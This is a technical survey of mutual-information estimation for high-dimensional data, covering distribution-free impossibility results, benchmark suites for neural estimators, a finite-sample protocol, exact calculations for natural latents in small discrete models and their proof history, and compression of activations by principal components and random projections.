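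The proof encodes X in Z. It keeps the first 40 binary digits of Z after the point and replaces the later ones with the digits of X. This changes Z by less than one part in a trillion, but X is now a function of Z, so X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Adding a little noise gives the variables a density again. A test that detected the original dependence would also reject independence on the altered data, where its false-positive rate has to be at most 5%. The full proof also covers tests that are sensitive to the later digits, by considering many ways of encoding X.

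The problem arises even for dependent distributions that are not close to any conditionally independent one. Shah and Peters show that, for bounded variables, some dependent distributions have a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every conditionally independent one. A random mixture of conditionally independent distributions can still imitate them, although no single one can.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by drawing a large number M of triples (x, y, z) and resampling from them. Each z occurs in only one triple, so it determines both x and y, and I(X;Y|Z) is zero under resampling, although I(X;Y) is ln M. A distribution-free lower bound on conditional mutual information can therefore exceed zero no more often than its permitted error rate.

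An informative upper bound is also impossible. Replacing the digits of X and Y beyond the 40th with the same long random string changes neither variable noticeably, but it makes their conditional mutual information at least the length of the string in bits. For a continuous latent, samples alone can neither confirm nor refute mediation.

Ordinary independence is easier to test, because comparing any statistic with its values on shuffled data controls the false alarms exactly.

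### What remains possible

Small amounts of information can be certified without assumptions. Train a critic on one part of the data to label pairs as real or shuffled, then test it on new pairs. Suppose it labels 90% of real pairs and 1% of shuffled ones as real. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information is at least

0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) = 3.8 nats

or 5.5 bits. With 10,000 new real pairs and 10,000 independent shuffled ones, the sampling error reduces the certified amount to about 5 bits at 99% confidence. The number of recorded coordinates doesn't matter, except that it may make a good critic harder to train.

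Mutual information can be bounded from above and below when both variables take a limited number of values. The intervals of Stefani and colleagues require this, so the impossibility result does not rule them out. In a second example, with two binary variables, the true mutual information was 0.105 bits, and 100,000 samples gave an interval from 0.053 to 0.157 bits. If one bins continuous variables first, only the lower end of the interval remains valid for the original variables. Conditional independence given Z is also testable when Z takes few values. If Z has two values, one can run an ordinary independence test on the samples with each value and combine the results. Methods that estimate entropy from fewer samples than bins, such as Valiant and Valiant's, are also consistent with the ceiling, because they require a known limit on the number of possible values.

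Upper bounds on entropy are also feasible for discrete data, because the cross-entropy of any model q, the average of −ln q(x), is at least as large as the entropy. If the loss on a single sample never exceeds F, McAllester and Stratos show that the average loss over N new samples is within F √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its expected value, with probability 1 − δ. For a loss limit of 2,000 bits and 10,000 samples, the margin is 33 bits at 99% confidence. One good model is enough to prove that the entropy is low. Proving that it is high is harder because it requires ruling out every better model, which McAllester and Stratos compare to showing that superintelligence is impossible. If a layer's activations T are a deterministic function of the input X and have been rounded to discrete values, I(X;T) equals H(T), so an upper bound on the entropy of T is also an upper bound on the mutual information.

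That last case relies on knowing how the network produced the data. Knowing the amount of noise in a layer helps similarly, because it excludes distributions concentrated on M points. Limiting how fine the detail in the density can be also excludes them. To test conditional independence, Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then testing whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The false-alarm rate is approximately correct if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of samples. The test misses any dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated. For neural estimators, *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) reports error bounds for networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. A larger network can approximate the best critic more closely, but it needs more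 samples to keep the estimation error small.

Another option is to measure a quantity other than mutual information. Robertson and Koyejo replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the definition of mutual information with total variation distance, for which the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2kN²), just below the maximum of 1. A critic's rate of correct answers on real pairs, plus its rate on shuffled pairs, minus 1, is a lower bound on this distance. Robertson and Koyejo use a language model as the critic, asking it whether two texts have the same source, to evaluate AI-written summaries, translations and reviews without reference answers. But the measure barely distinguishes between large amounts of information. A copy of a variable with K equally likely values scores 1 − 1/K, so 10 shared bits already score 0.999. Ozair and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability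 would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike mutual information, it changes when one rescales a layer.

Finally, the theorems don't apply to estimates that carry no guarantee, so an estimate of 100 bits from 10,000 samples can be accurate. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator, the difference of two cross-entropies, that is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The evidence for such an estimate has to come from testing the method on similar data with known mutual information.

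## Benchmarks where the true value is known

Researchers have mostly tested estimators on correlated Gaussian variables, whose mutual information has an exact formula. Estimators that do well on Gaussian variables often do badly on other distributions.

### Gaussian pairs

If X and Y are two Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, then

I(X;Y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats

Mutual information adds across independent pairs, so d independent Gaussian pairs with the same correlation ρ share −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²) nats. Twenty pairs with a correlation of 0.74 share about 8 nats, and Song and Ermon compared InfoNCE, NWJ and SMILE in this setting. Piras and colleagues also tested on two non-Gaussian distributions with exact formulas, but in these each variable has only one coordinate.

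The Gaussian test is convenient but easy. The ideal critic score for one pair is

T(x,y) = ρ/(1 − ρ²) × [xy − (ρ/2)(x² + y²)]

plus a constant, and a small network can learn such a quadratic function. One can even do without a network. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) estimates the correlations directly and puts them into the formula. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore treat CCA as a minimum standard: a neural estimator that fails where a linear method succeeds is not using all the structure in the data.

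### Forty tasks made by distortion

One can draw Gaussian pairs with known mutual information and then distort X and Y separately with invertible maps, which leave the mutual information unchanged. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves that any continuous one-to-one map preserves it, even one that adds coordinates. The paper uses this result to build 40 tasks, most with 1 to 25 coordinates per variable and all with a true value of at most about 2 nats.

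Some distortions, such as the half-cube map, act on one coordinate at a time. The half-cube map raises the absolute value of each number to the power 1.5 and keeps its sign, which makes extreme values more extreme. The spiral map mixes coordinates by rotating each point around the origin through an angle proportional to its squared distance from it. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so one can always work out the angle and rotate the point back.

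Other tasks start from Student distributions, in which extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. X and Y have no linear correlation, but a single random scale multiplies both, so an extreme X makes an extreme Y more likely.

Czyż and colleagues ran nine estimators on 10,000 samples per task. Most of them handled ordinary Gaussian data and pairs of single numbers well. The main failures were as follows:

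- **Sparse dependence.** In some tasks, only two pairs of coordinates carry the information and the rest are noise. The nearest-neighbour estimator found about 70% of the true value with five coordinates per variable and 10% with 25. The neural estimators picked out the informative coordinates and stayed stable.
- **Long tails.** Every estimator struggled with the Student tasks. Compressing the extreme values helped, but the results remained far worse than on comparable Gaussian data. The trained critics had not learned the correct pointwise mutual information, and Czyż and colleagues have no explanation for the nearest-neighbour estimator's failure.
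- **Spirals.** With three coordinates per variable, the neural estimators were accurate up to 5 nats on Gaussian data, but only up to about 2 nats after the spiral.

The last result matters for comparing networks because a layer that has warped the same content more than another can get a lower estimate even though the true values are equal.

Czyż and colleagues acknowledge that their suite doesn't cover every joint distribution, because its tasks all start from a few simple distributions and distort X and Y separately.

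### Images and text with a known number of shared bits

Kyungeun Lee and Wonjong Rhee's *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* describes how to build pairs of real images whose mutual information is known exactly. In one example, a fair coin toss selects the digit 0 or 1, X is a random MNIST image of that digit, and Y is a different random image of the same digit. X and Y are related only through the coin toss, so by the data processing inequality they share at most 1 bit. If a classifier can identify the digit in each image without error, they also share at least 1 bit, so their mutual information is exactly 1 bit even though each image has 784 pixels.

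Tiling several such images together gives several bits. Flipping the digit chosen for Y with probability β gives fractional values of 1 − H(β) bits per image, where H(β) is the entropy of a coin with bias β. For example, a β of 0.11 gives half a bit. For text, Lee and Rhee replace the images with embeddings of film reviews from the language model BERT, which they fine-tuned so that a simple classifier could identify each review's class from its embedding.

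The number of pixels hardly affected the estimates. When images that shared 1 bit were resized from 10 × 10 to 100 × 100 pixels, the NWJ, MINE and InfoNCE estimates all stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 bits. The number of independent shared bits mattered much more. Estimates became unreliable above about 4 shared bits on Gaussian data, 36 on images and 64 on text. Deepening the critic from one layer to five did not help. Putting photographs behind the digit images made the estimates worse, and with the photographs at full strength, every estimate except MINE's fell to zero.

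No estimator was best everywhere. These are the mean squared errors at a true value of 10 bits.

| | Gaussian | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWJ | 8.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| MINE | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| InfoNCE | 18.4 | 16.7 | 17.8 |

Lee and Rhee also passed X and Y through ResNet-50, a standard image network that they had trained on the digits, and estimated the mutual information between the two sets of activations at each layer. The true value cannot rise from one layer to the next, but the estimates did, because they were too low in the lower layers and accurate in the upper ones. They also jumped where the size of the layer's output changed. A likely explanation for the rise is that the upper layers present the digit in a form that a critic can learn easily. Differences in the estimates between layers can therefore reflect how easily a critic can extract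 the information rather than how much there is.

### Checks that need no true value

When the true value is unknown, one can still test whether estimates behave as mutual information must. Song and Ermon used three such tests. One is the doubling test, which the critic-based estimators failed on images. The others check that the estimate is zero for independent variables and that it does not rise when a variable is processed further. The ResNet-50 estimates above fail the last test.

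Lee and Rhee call Song and Ermon's analysis potentially misleading because it does not compare the estimates with a true value. But the two sets of results are compatible, because an image and its top rows share all the information in those rows, which is probably far more than the 10 bits in the table above.

The checks are useful mainly for rejecting estimators, because an estimator that always returned zero would pass all three, and so would one that always returned half the true value.

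### How many samples the latent dimension requires

Lee and Rhee's resizing test suggests that the number of recorded coordinates is not what makes estimation hard. Abdelaleem and colleagues' central claim is that the number of samples needed depends on the latent dimension instead.

They support it with a result from random matrix theory, which describes the correlations that appear by chance in a finite sample. Suppose K_Z independent Gaussian pairs, each with correlation ρ, carry all the dependence. The real correlations stand out from the chance ones only if the number of samples exceeds

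N* = (K_Z/2) × ((1 − ρ)/ρ)²

When the correlations are weak, this grows as K_Z²/I, where I is the total mutual information.

The test of the claim on nonlinear data used the random-network data with 500 coordinates per variable on which the nearest-neighbour estimator had failed. The true value stayed at 4 bits, and only the number of hidden pairs that shared it changed. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula.

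| Hidden pairs | Bits per pair | ρ | N* | InfoNCE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.65 | about 1 | near 4 bits with a few hundred samples |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.23 | about 550 | only part of the 4 bits with about 100,000 |
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.11 | about 18,000 | far below 4 bits with about 100,000 |

The threshold of 1 sample is not a practical figure, since the formula assumes many pairs and concerns detection rather than accuracy. Still, a few hundred samples were enough for ten hidden pairs, which would also have needed about 18,000 if the requirement had depended on the 500 recorded coordinates.

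However, the experiment fixes the total at 4 bits, so adding pairs also weakens each one, and by the formula this weakening accounts for most of the increase in N*. A hundred pairs as strong as the original ten would raise N* only tenfold, but they would share 40 bits, far more than InfoNCE can measure with any feasible batch size.

### A protocol for finite data

For data with a low latent dimension, Abdelaleem and colleagues propose the following procedure:

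1. Hold back a test batch and train the critic on the rest. After each pass through the data, compute the estimate on both. Find the pass at which the test estimate peaks, and take the training estimate from that pass.
2. Split the data into γ equal parts that don't overlap, for γ from 1 to 10. Repeat step 1 on every part and average the results for each γ.
3. Use a separable critic. Start with vectors of length 1 for x and y, and lengthen them until the estimates stop rising.
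4. Plot the average estimate against γ. Each part has N/γ samples, so γ = 0 corresponds to unlimited data. Fit a quadratic curve, and if its squared coefficient is more than a tenth of its linear one, drop the largest γ and fit again. If only γ ≤ 5 remains, report that the estimate is unreliable.
5. Otherwise, fit a straight line and report its value at γ = 0, with a prediction interval from the fit.

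Step 1 is unusual because it reports a value from the training samples, where a critic can score highly by memorising. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the test value is too low on average when the critic is close to ideal, but this doesn't prove that the training value is right. Their evidence for the training value is that it never significantly exceeded the true value in their experiments. The training value is not a lower bound on the mutual information, so a claim that needs one should use InfoNCE or NWJ on new pairs.

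At higher values they recommend VSIB, a modified critic that adds random noise to its two vectors and is penalised for storing too much information in them, which discourages memorising. At a true value of 8 bits with ten hidden pairs, plain SMILE increasingly overestimated as the sample grew, while SMILE with VSIB was accurate from about a hundred samples upwards.

### Results and underestimates

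The table shows estimates for the data with 500 coordinates per variable, ten hidden pairs and a true value of 4 bits.

| | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol with InfoNCE | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| f-DIME, best version | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.05 |
| Latent MI (compresses X and Y separately first) | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE | failed | 131 or 412, depending on the version |

The nearest-neighbour estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. The protocol's result with 256 samples is impressive, but its estimate from the larger sample was worse, and the interval excluded the true value. The interval measures scatter around the fitted line, so it does not account for an error that affects every subset equally.

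With 256 samples, the f-DIME curve passed the straightness test in step 4 and gave an estimate of 1.14 bits, even though the points at large γ fell systematically below the line. Abdelaleem and colleagues noticed this and now recommend checking for it as well.

They also ran the protocol on the 40 tasks of Czyż and colleagues, where it generally matched or beat plain InfoNCE. The Student tasks remained difficult. For one with two coordinates per variable and a true value of 0.43 nats, the protocol gave 0.27 ± 0.09. Two spiral tasks are more worrying because the estimates were too low but both fits passed the straightness test. These tasks had three and five coordinates per variable and a true value of 1.02 nats, and the protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04 and 0.64 ± 0.04. The paper says that the diagnostic identified the critic as too small here, but its results table does not show this. A critic with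 256 units per layer instead of 16 gave 0.99 ± 0.05 and 1.04 ± 0.08, and only the second fit failed the test, although its estimate was correct. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that an inadequate critic can produce a straight line and a wrong answer.

Another underestimate may come from the benchmark itself. When the random networks had only 10 outputs instead of 500, every estimator gave a result below the nominal value, even with unlimited data. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute this to information lost when such a network maps different inputs to nearly the same output. If they are right, the true mutual information for these data is below the nominal value by an unknown amount.

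Two tests used real images, paired by class as in Lee and Rhee's suite. In the first, X was a rotated and rescaled MNIST digit and Y was another example of the same digit with added noise. With ten classes, the true mutual information is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples of 784 pixels each, and it appears to underestimate with fewer than about 4,000 samples.

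The second test used CIFAR photographs. With a critic trained from scratch, estimates were still rising at the largest sample sizes. When the critic instead received the output of a pretrained image classifier, estimates settled quickly, at about 3 bits for 10 classes (the maximum possible is 3.3) and 4 bits for 100 classes (the maximum is 6.6). Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the gap to classes that look alike, and treat the settled values as empirical upper bounds. But by the data processing inequality, these values reflect only the information the classifier keeps, so a better classifier might reveal more. The true value is unknown, so the CIFAR results show that the estimates are stable but not whether they are accurate.

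### How MIST compares

Gritsai and colleagues tested MIST, their pretrained estimator, on data with true mutual information of up to 40 nats. The table gives mean squared errors. VCE and FMMI are two recent estimators based on flows.

| | Familiar families, 300–500 samples | New families, 300–500 samples | New families, 10–100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 0.28 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| CCA | 6.7 | 12 | 4,000 |
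| FMMI | 17 | 22 | 33 |
| VCE | 16 | 24 | 26 |
| Nearest neighbours | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| InfoNCE | 32 | 50 | 320 |

MIST has the lowest error in each column, but its advantage depends on the comparison. Gritsai and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour estimator the next strongest method, but VCE and FMMI have lower errors throughout, and with 300 to 500 samples from new families even CCA comes close to MIST. The spreads that Gritsai and colleagues report are larger than the averages, so this last gap may not be meaningful. (VCE also failed on nearly half of the smallest samples from new families.)

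An error of 8.8 corresponds to a typical miss of about 3 nats. The new families are also less new than the name suggests, because they come from the same software as the training data, with the same set of distortions. MIST succeeds with up to 32 dimensions, while the protocol of Abdelaleem and colleagues succeeds with hundreds of coordinates but few hidden variables.

### The latent dimension of real activations

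The high-dimensional tests on which estimators did well had a low latent dimension by design. Some used ten hidden pairs of variables, and others used pairs of images that shared only a class. Lee and Rhee's suite includes BERT embeddings, but only after fine-tuning had made one class label easy to decode from each. These tests don't show how many variables carry the dependence between a language model's activations and its input, or between the activations of two models that read the same text.

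The answer will also depend on what is being compared. A layer and a yes-or-no label share at most 1 bit, and a critic needs to find only the directions that predict the label. Two models that both represent vocabulary, grammar, topic and tone could share hundreds of variables, many of them weakly.

Abdelaleem and colleagues suggest taking the latent dimension to be the vector length at which the estimates stop rising in step 3 of their protocol. This works only if the sample is large enough to detect every variable that matters. Suppose two models share ten strong variables with 0.4 bits each and a thousand weak ones with 0.004 bits each, 8 bits in all. By the formula for N*, detecting the weak variables would take nearly 80,000 samples. With 10,000 samples, the estimate would probably level off near 4 bits at a vector length of about ten, and the line in step 5 could still be perfectly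 straight.

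## Exact calculation in small discrete models

Estimation is necessary only when the joint distribution is unknown. If every variable takes a limited number of values and the probability of each input is known, a computer can list every case, build the full probability table and calculate mutual information directly from its definition. The result has no sampling error and doesn't depend on a critic or a choice of neighbourhood. But the system must have few enough cases to list, so researchers have mostly used this method on toy models.

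### Two noisy readings of one bit

Suppose Λ is a hidden fair bit, and X₁ and X₂ are two readings of it, each wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. We can list the probabilities of all eight combinations of Λ, X₁ and X₂ to find out how close Λ comes to being a natural latent for the two readings.

| X₁, X₂ | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 0, 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
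| 1, 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 1, 1 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 |

The mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), is zero because the readings are independent given Λ. For each value of X₁, Λ equals X₁ with probability 0.9, so the redundancy error, H(Λ|X₁), is the entropy of a 90/10 split, which is 0.469 bits. By symmetry, H(Λ|X₂) is also 0.469 bits.

Whether the redundancy error is small depends on how much information the readings share. They disagree 18% of the time, so H(X₁|X₂) is 0.680 bits and I(X₁;X₂) is 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits. The redundancy error is larger than this, so Λ is a poor natural latent here even though it generated the data. The next table compares Λ with two other candidates and repeats the calculation for readings that are wrong only 1% of the time. All errors are in bits, and the redundancy column gives the larger of the two.

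| Candidate | Mediation, 10% wrong | Redundancy, 10% wrong | Mediation, 1% wrong | Redundancy, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.680 | 0 | 0.140 |
| Constant | 0.320 | 0 | 0.860 | 0 |

With a 1% error rate in each reading, the readings have 0.860 bits of mutual information and the hidden bit is a good approximate natural latent. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any variable that mediates exactly between the readings leaves at most 2 × 0.081 = 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit.

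### What listing every case costs

Each additional binary input doubles the number of cases to enumerate. Twenty inputs give 1,048,576 cases, which take about a second to process at a million cases per second. Forty inputs give 1.1 × 10¹² cases, which take 13 days at the same speed, and sixty inputs would take over 36,000 years. An MNIST digit with every pixel either black or white has about 10²³⁶ possible values.

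The number of candidate latents grows even faster. A latent that is a function of two readings groups the possible pairs of values. Two binary readings have four pairs, which can be grouped in 15 ways. With three values each there are 21,147 ways, and with four values each, over 10 billion. If the latent can also be random, its probabilities vary continuously, so the candidates cannot all be listed. The search then needs a numerical optimiser, which can miss the best latent even though it computes the exact errors of each latent it tries.

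### Exact information planes for quantised networks

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment has only 4,096 possible inputs, so all of them can be enumerated. However, they sorted each unit's activations into 30 bins after the network had computed them. The network used the unbinned values, so mutual information calculated from the bins can show a loss of information that the next layer still received.

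Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, closed this gap by rounding the activations inside the network. At every step of training, they mapped each unit's output to one of 256 evenly spaced values between the layer's smallest and largest activations, and passed only that value to the next layer. I(X;T) then equals H(T), and running every input through the network and counting how often each state occurs gives its value.

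They trained the network 50 times with each of two activation functions, tanh and ReLU, and averaged the results. Tanh maps every input to a value between −1 and 1, while ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Compression | Compression |
| Last hidden layer | Compression | No compression, and a slight late rise in I(X;T) |
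| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | Little or no compression |

Since these values contain no estimation error, the ReLU result refutes the claim that hidden layers always compress during training. The tanh result shows only that compression can happen in the last hidden layer of a small network with this precision. Almost no information disappeared between layers with 32-bit activations, while much more did with 4-bit activations, though the 4-bit network also fitted the data less well.

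Lorenzen and colleagues also repeated the earlier binning analysis on ordinary networks. With 30 bins, the tanh network showed compression in every layer, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported. With the same number of bins, some deeper layers of the ReLU network appeared to hold more information about the label than shallower ones, which is impossible.

On MNIST digits, the method was informative only for a deliberately narrow network, with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. These layers showed small compression phases, but the network's accuracy was only about 90%. In wider networks, which exceeded 95%, mutual information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last, which means that nearly every image had its own pattern of activations. This is expected, because two units with 256 levels each have 65,536 possible states, about as many as there are images, and ten units have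 about 10²⁴. The exact values also hold only for the images in the dataset.

### A counterexample with two million bits

Some distributions are regular enough to allow exact calculation without listing every outcome. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) uses such a distribution to test whether two agents must have natural latents with about the same content if their predictions differ by only a small Kullback-Leibler divergence.

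In the example, a channel receives a million random bits, X₁, and outputs another million, X₂. If the channel works, the output copies the input, and if it is broken, the output is random. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working. For Alice, X₁ is a natural latent with an error of about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with about the same error. Alice's latent holds a million bits and Bob's holds none, yet the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction.

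As the strings get longer and the probabilities smaller, the errors can shrink towards zero while the gap between the latents grows exponentially relative to the divergence. So no general bound of the kind the post sought can exist. One objection is that the two agents hold very different beliefs, and that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is a poor measure of how close they are. A commenter also questioned whether latents should be robust in this sense, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers think about a whole system.

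### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The redundancy condition in the worked example requires each reading to determine the latent almost completely. Earlier work on natural latents used a looser condition, which only requires each reading to add little information about the latent once the other is known, so that I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) are both small. A latent that satisfies mediation is a stochastic natural latent if it meets the looser condition and a deterministic natural latent if it meets the stricter one.

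With a 10% error rate, one reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. Both readings together leave 0.258 bits on average, so the looser redundancy error is 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits. A coin's exact bias can also meet the looser condition, although no finite number of flips determines the bias.

If a stochastic natural latent has exactly zero error, then a deterministic natural latent with zero error also exists. As *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) explains, the possible pairs of values must then fall into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block, and the block's label is a deterministic latent. For approximate latents, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that there is a constant C such that some deterministic latent always has a total error (the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors) at most C times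 that of any stochastic one. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own proof that August.

### A proof that failed

Their proof depended on a result from their 2025 paper, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling a latent Λ means drawing a new value, Λ′, from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. Once X₂ is known, X₁ gives no further information about Λ′, so one of the redundancy errors is exactly zero. The paper claimed to prove that the other is at most nine times the original error. A numerical search over distributions seemed to support this bound, with a worst ratio of about eight.

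Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through the argument and found a distribution with a ratio above ten, then others in which the ratio grows without limit. The proof had replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a quadratic approximation, which is accurate when the two distributions give each outcome nearly the same probability. The proof's method of shrinking the errors did not ensure this.

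The search had missed these cases partly because of rounding. In the counterexamples, one outcome has almost all the probability, and in one version other outcomes have probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it stores 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ as exactly 1. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own search and dismissed them as numerical error. Harwood and Gillen checked their counterexamples using software with adjustable precision, but even that sometimes lost digits without warning.

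*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) restated the resampling result with a different measure of error but left the original conjecture open.

### Searching for the worst ratio

A constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ can always serve as deterministic latents, with total errors I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁) respectively. As Harwood notes, the total error of the best deterministic latent is therefore at most the smallest of these three. In numerical tests on one family of pairs of binary variables, its error was very close to this bound.

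Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, used an optimiser to look for distributions where a stochastic latent does much better than any deterministic one. For two binary variables, the largest ratio of deterministic to stochastic total error they found was about 1.82. Two fair bits that disagree 11% of the time reproduce this result. A constant and a copy of one bit both have a total error of about 0.50 bits, and no other function of the two bits does better. A stochastic latent that gives the bits' shared value 95% of the time when they agree, and a random value when they disagree, has a mediation error of 0.070 bits and two looser redundancy errors of 0.103 bits each, for a total of 0.275. This example proves that C is at least 1.82.

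For variables with three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but only because the optimiser had converged to a poor latent, and this problem worsened quickly as the number of values grew. Harwood and Gillen took the results as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture.

They also hoped to prove it by showing that a stochastic latent's error cannot be much smaller than the error of the best constant or copy. A commenter refuted this with another exact example, in which X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2k fair bits, with the first k bits identical and the rest independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but a constant or a copy has an error of k bits. No example with binary variables could have shown this, because a variable with only two values cannot be partly shared in this way.

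### The current status

The August 2025 post now has a note that its proof was invalid and that a new one exists. The new proof, from August 2026, is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and establishes the conjecture for any two variables with finitely many values, with C = 1,771. That constant is too large for most practical purposes, since a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits would guarantee only that a deterministic one exists with an error of at most 1.8 bits. Contributors have since reported reducing C to 96. Another contributor reports a proof that C must be at least 1.948, which is higher than any reliable ratio from the searches with two or three values.

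The first worked example refutes a stronger version of the conjecture, which says that some deterministic latent always has no more mediation error than the stochastic one and a redundancy error at most a constant times larger. Let the readings be wrong 10% of the time, and let the stochastic latent copy X₁ 1% of the time and otherwise stay blank. Its mediation error is 0.317 bits and its total redundancy error is 0.007 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.320 bits, which is slightly too high. Each of the other 14 ways of grouping the pairs (X₁, X₂) gives a total redundancy error of at least 0.680 bits, about 100 times the stochastic latent's. Copying X₁ more rarely makes this ratio as large as one likes.

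The proven version holds for every finite distribution, so it applies to the rounded activations of a network of any size. It doesn't show that these activations have a stochastic natural latent with a small error, and finding one in a table of two binary variables doesn't make it likely that a large network has one.

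## Compressing activations before measuring them

Nearest-neighbour estimators and MIST, the pretrained estimator of Gritsai and colleagues, need variables with far fewer coordinates than a typical layer has. One option is to compress each activation vector into a much shorter one and measure the mutual information between the short vectors. This can work if a few latent dimensions carry the dependence, as they did in the benchmarks, and the compressor keeps those dimensions.

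### What the data processing inequality promises

If Z_X and Z_Y are compressed versions of X and Y, the data processing inequality gives I(Z_X;Z_Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, write the loss from compressing Y alone as

I(X;Y) − I(X;Z_Y) = h(X|Z_Y) − h(X|Y)

where h is the entropy of a continuous variable. The loss is the extra uncertainty about X for someone who has only the summary of Y.

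The inequality holds for true values, but an estimate from a finite sample can still be too high. If X and Y are independent, the true value is zero and nearest-neighbour estimates scatter around zero, so many are too high. *MVP-LAM* (2026), a paper on robot learning, applies a random projection before estimating the mutual information between its model's internal codes and a robot's actions. It describes the estimate as a lower bound on the true mutual information. The true value after projection is a lower bound, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be one.

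The risk is greater when the compressor is trained on the samples used for the estimate. Suppose X and Y are unrelated variables with 100 coordinates each. With 200 samples or fewer, some weighted sum of X's coordinates always correlates perfectly with some weighted sum of Y's within the sample. Compressing each variable to its weighted sum would give a very high estimate of mutual information, even though the true value is zero. As with a critic, the remedy is to fit the compressor on one set of samples and estimate mutual information on another.

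A compressed estimate can therefore help support a claim that two models share a lot of content, but it can't show that a layer has discarded information about its input, because the compressor may have discarded it instead. For natural latents, compressing the observed variables can only lower the true mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), so a latent can look like a better mediator than it is. Compression can only raise the redundancy error, H(Λ|Xᵢ).

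### Principal components

Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the data vary most. A common rule is to keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.

Suppose X and Y have 100 independent coordinates each. In both variables, 99 coordinates are private, meaning independent of the other variable, and have variance 1. The last coordinate has variance 0.01, and its values in X and Y have a correlation of 0.99. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.99²), or about 2.8 bits.

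Each variable has a total variance of 99.01. The first 98 components account for 98.98% of it, so the 99% rule keeps 99 components and drops only the last, which is the shared coordinate. The summary retains 99.99% of the variance, but the mutual information falls from 2.8 bits to zero.

This happens because variance depends on the scale of a coordinate and mutual information doesn't. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation only partly helps, because all directions then have equal variance and the choice among them is arbitrary. Ten randomly chosen directions from each variable would share about 0.007 bits on average. A network could also store the same content in rotated form, so that each recorded coordinate is a mixture with a variance of about 0.99. Rescaling the coordinates would then leave the shared direction as weak as before.

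### Random projections and sliced mutual information

A random projection doesn't favour high-variance directions deliberately, but a single one may miss the shared signal. Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, average over all of them:

SI(X;Y) = average of I(θ·X; φ·Y) over random directions θ and φ

Each term in sliced mutual information involves only two scalar variables, so it is easy to estimate. Sliced mutual information never exceeds I(X;Y), is zero only if the variables are independent, and doesn't change if the data are rotated. InfoNet, the pretrained estimator described earlier, handles vectors in much the same way.

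However, its value can be very different from the mutual information. The table gives both for three pairs of Gaussian variables, each with 100 coordinates of variance 1.

| Dependence between X and Y | Mutual information (bits) | Sliced mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared coordinate with correlation 0.99, and 99 private ones | 2.8 | 0.00007 |
| 100 different shared coordinates, each with correlation 0.99 | 283 | 0.007 |
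| One shared coordinate with correlation 0.99, copied 100 times | 2.8 | 2.8 |

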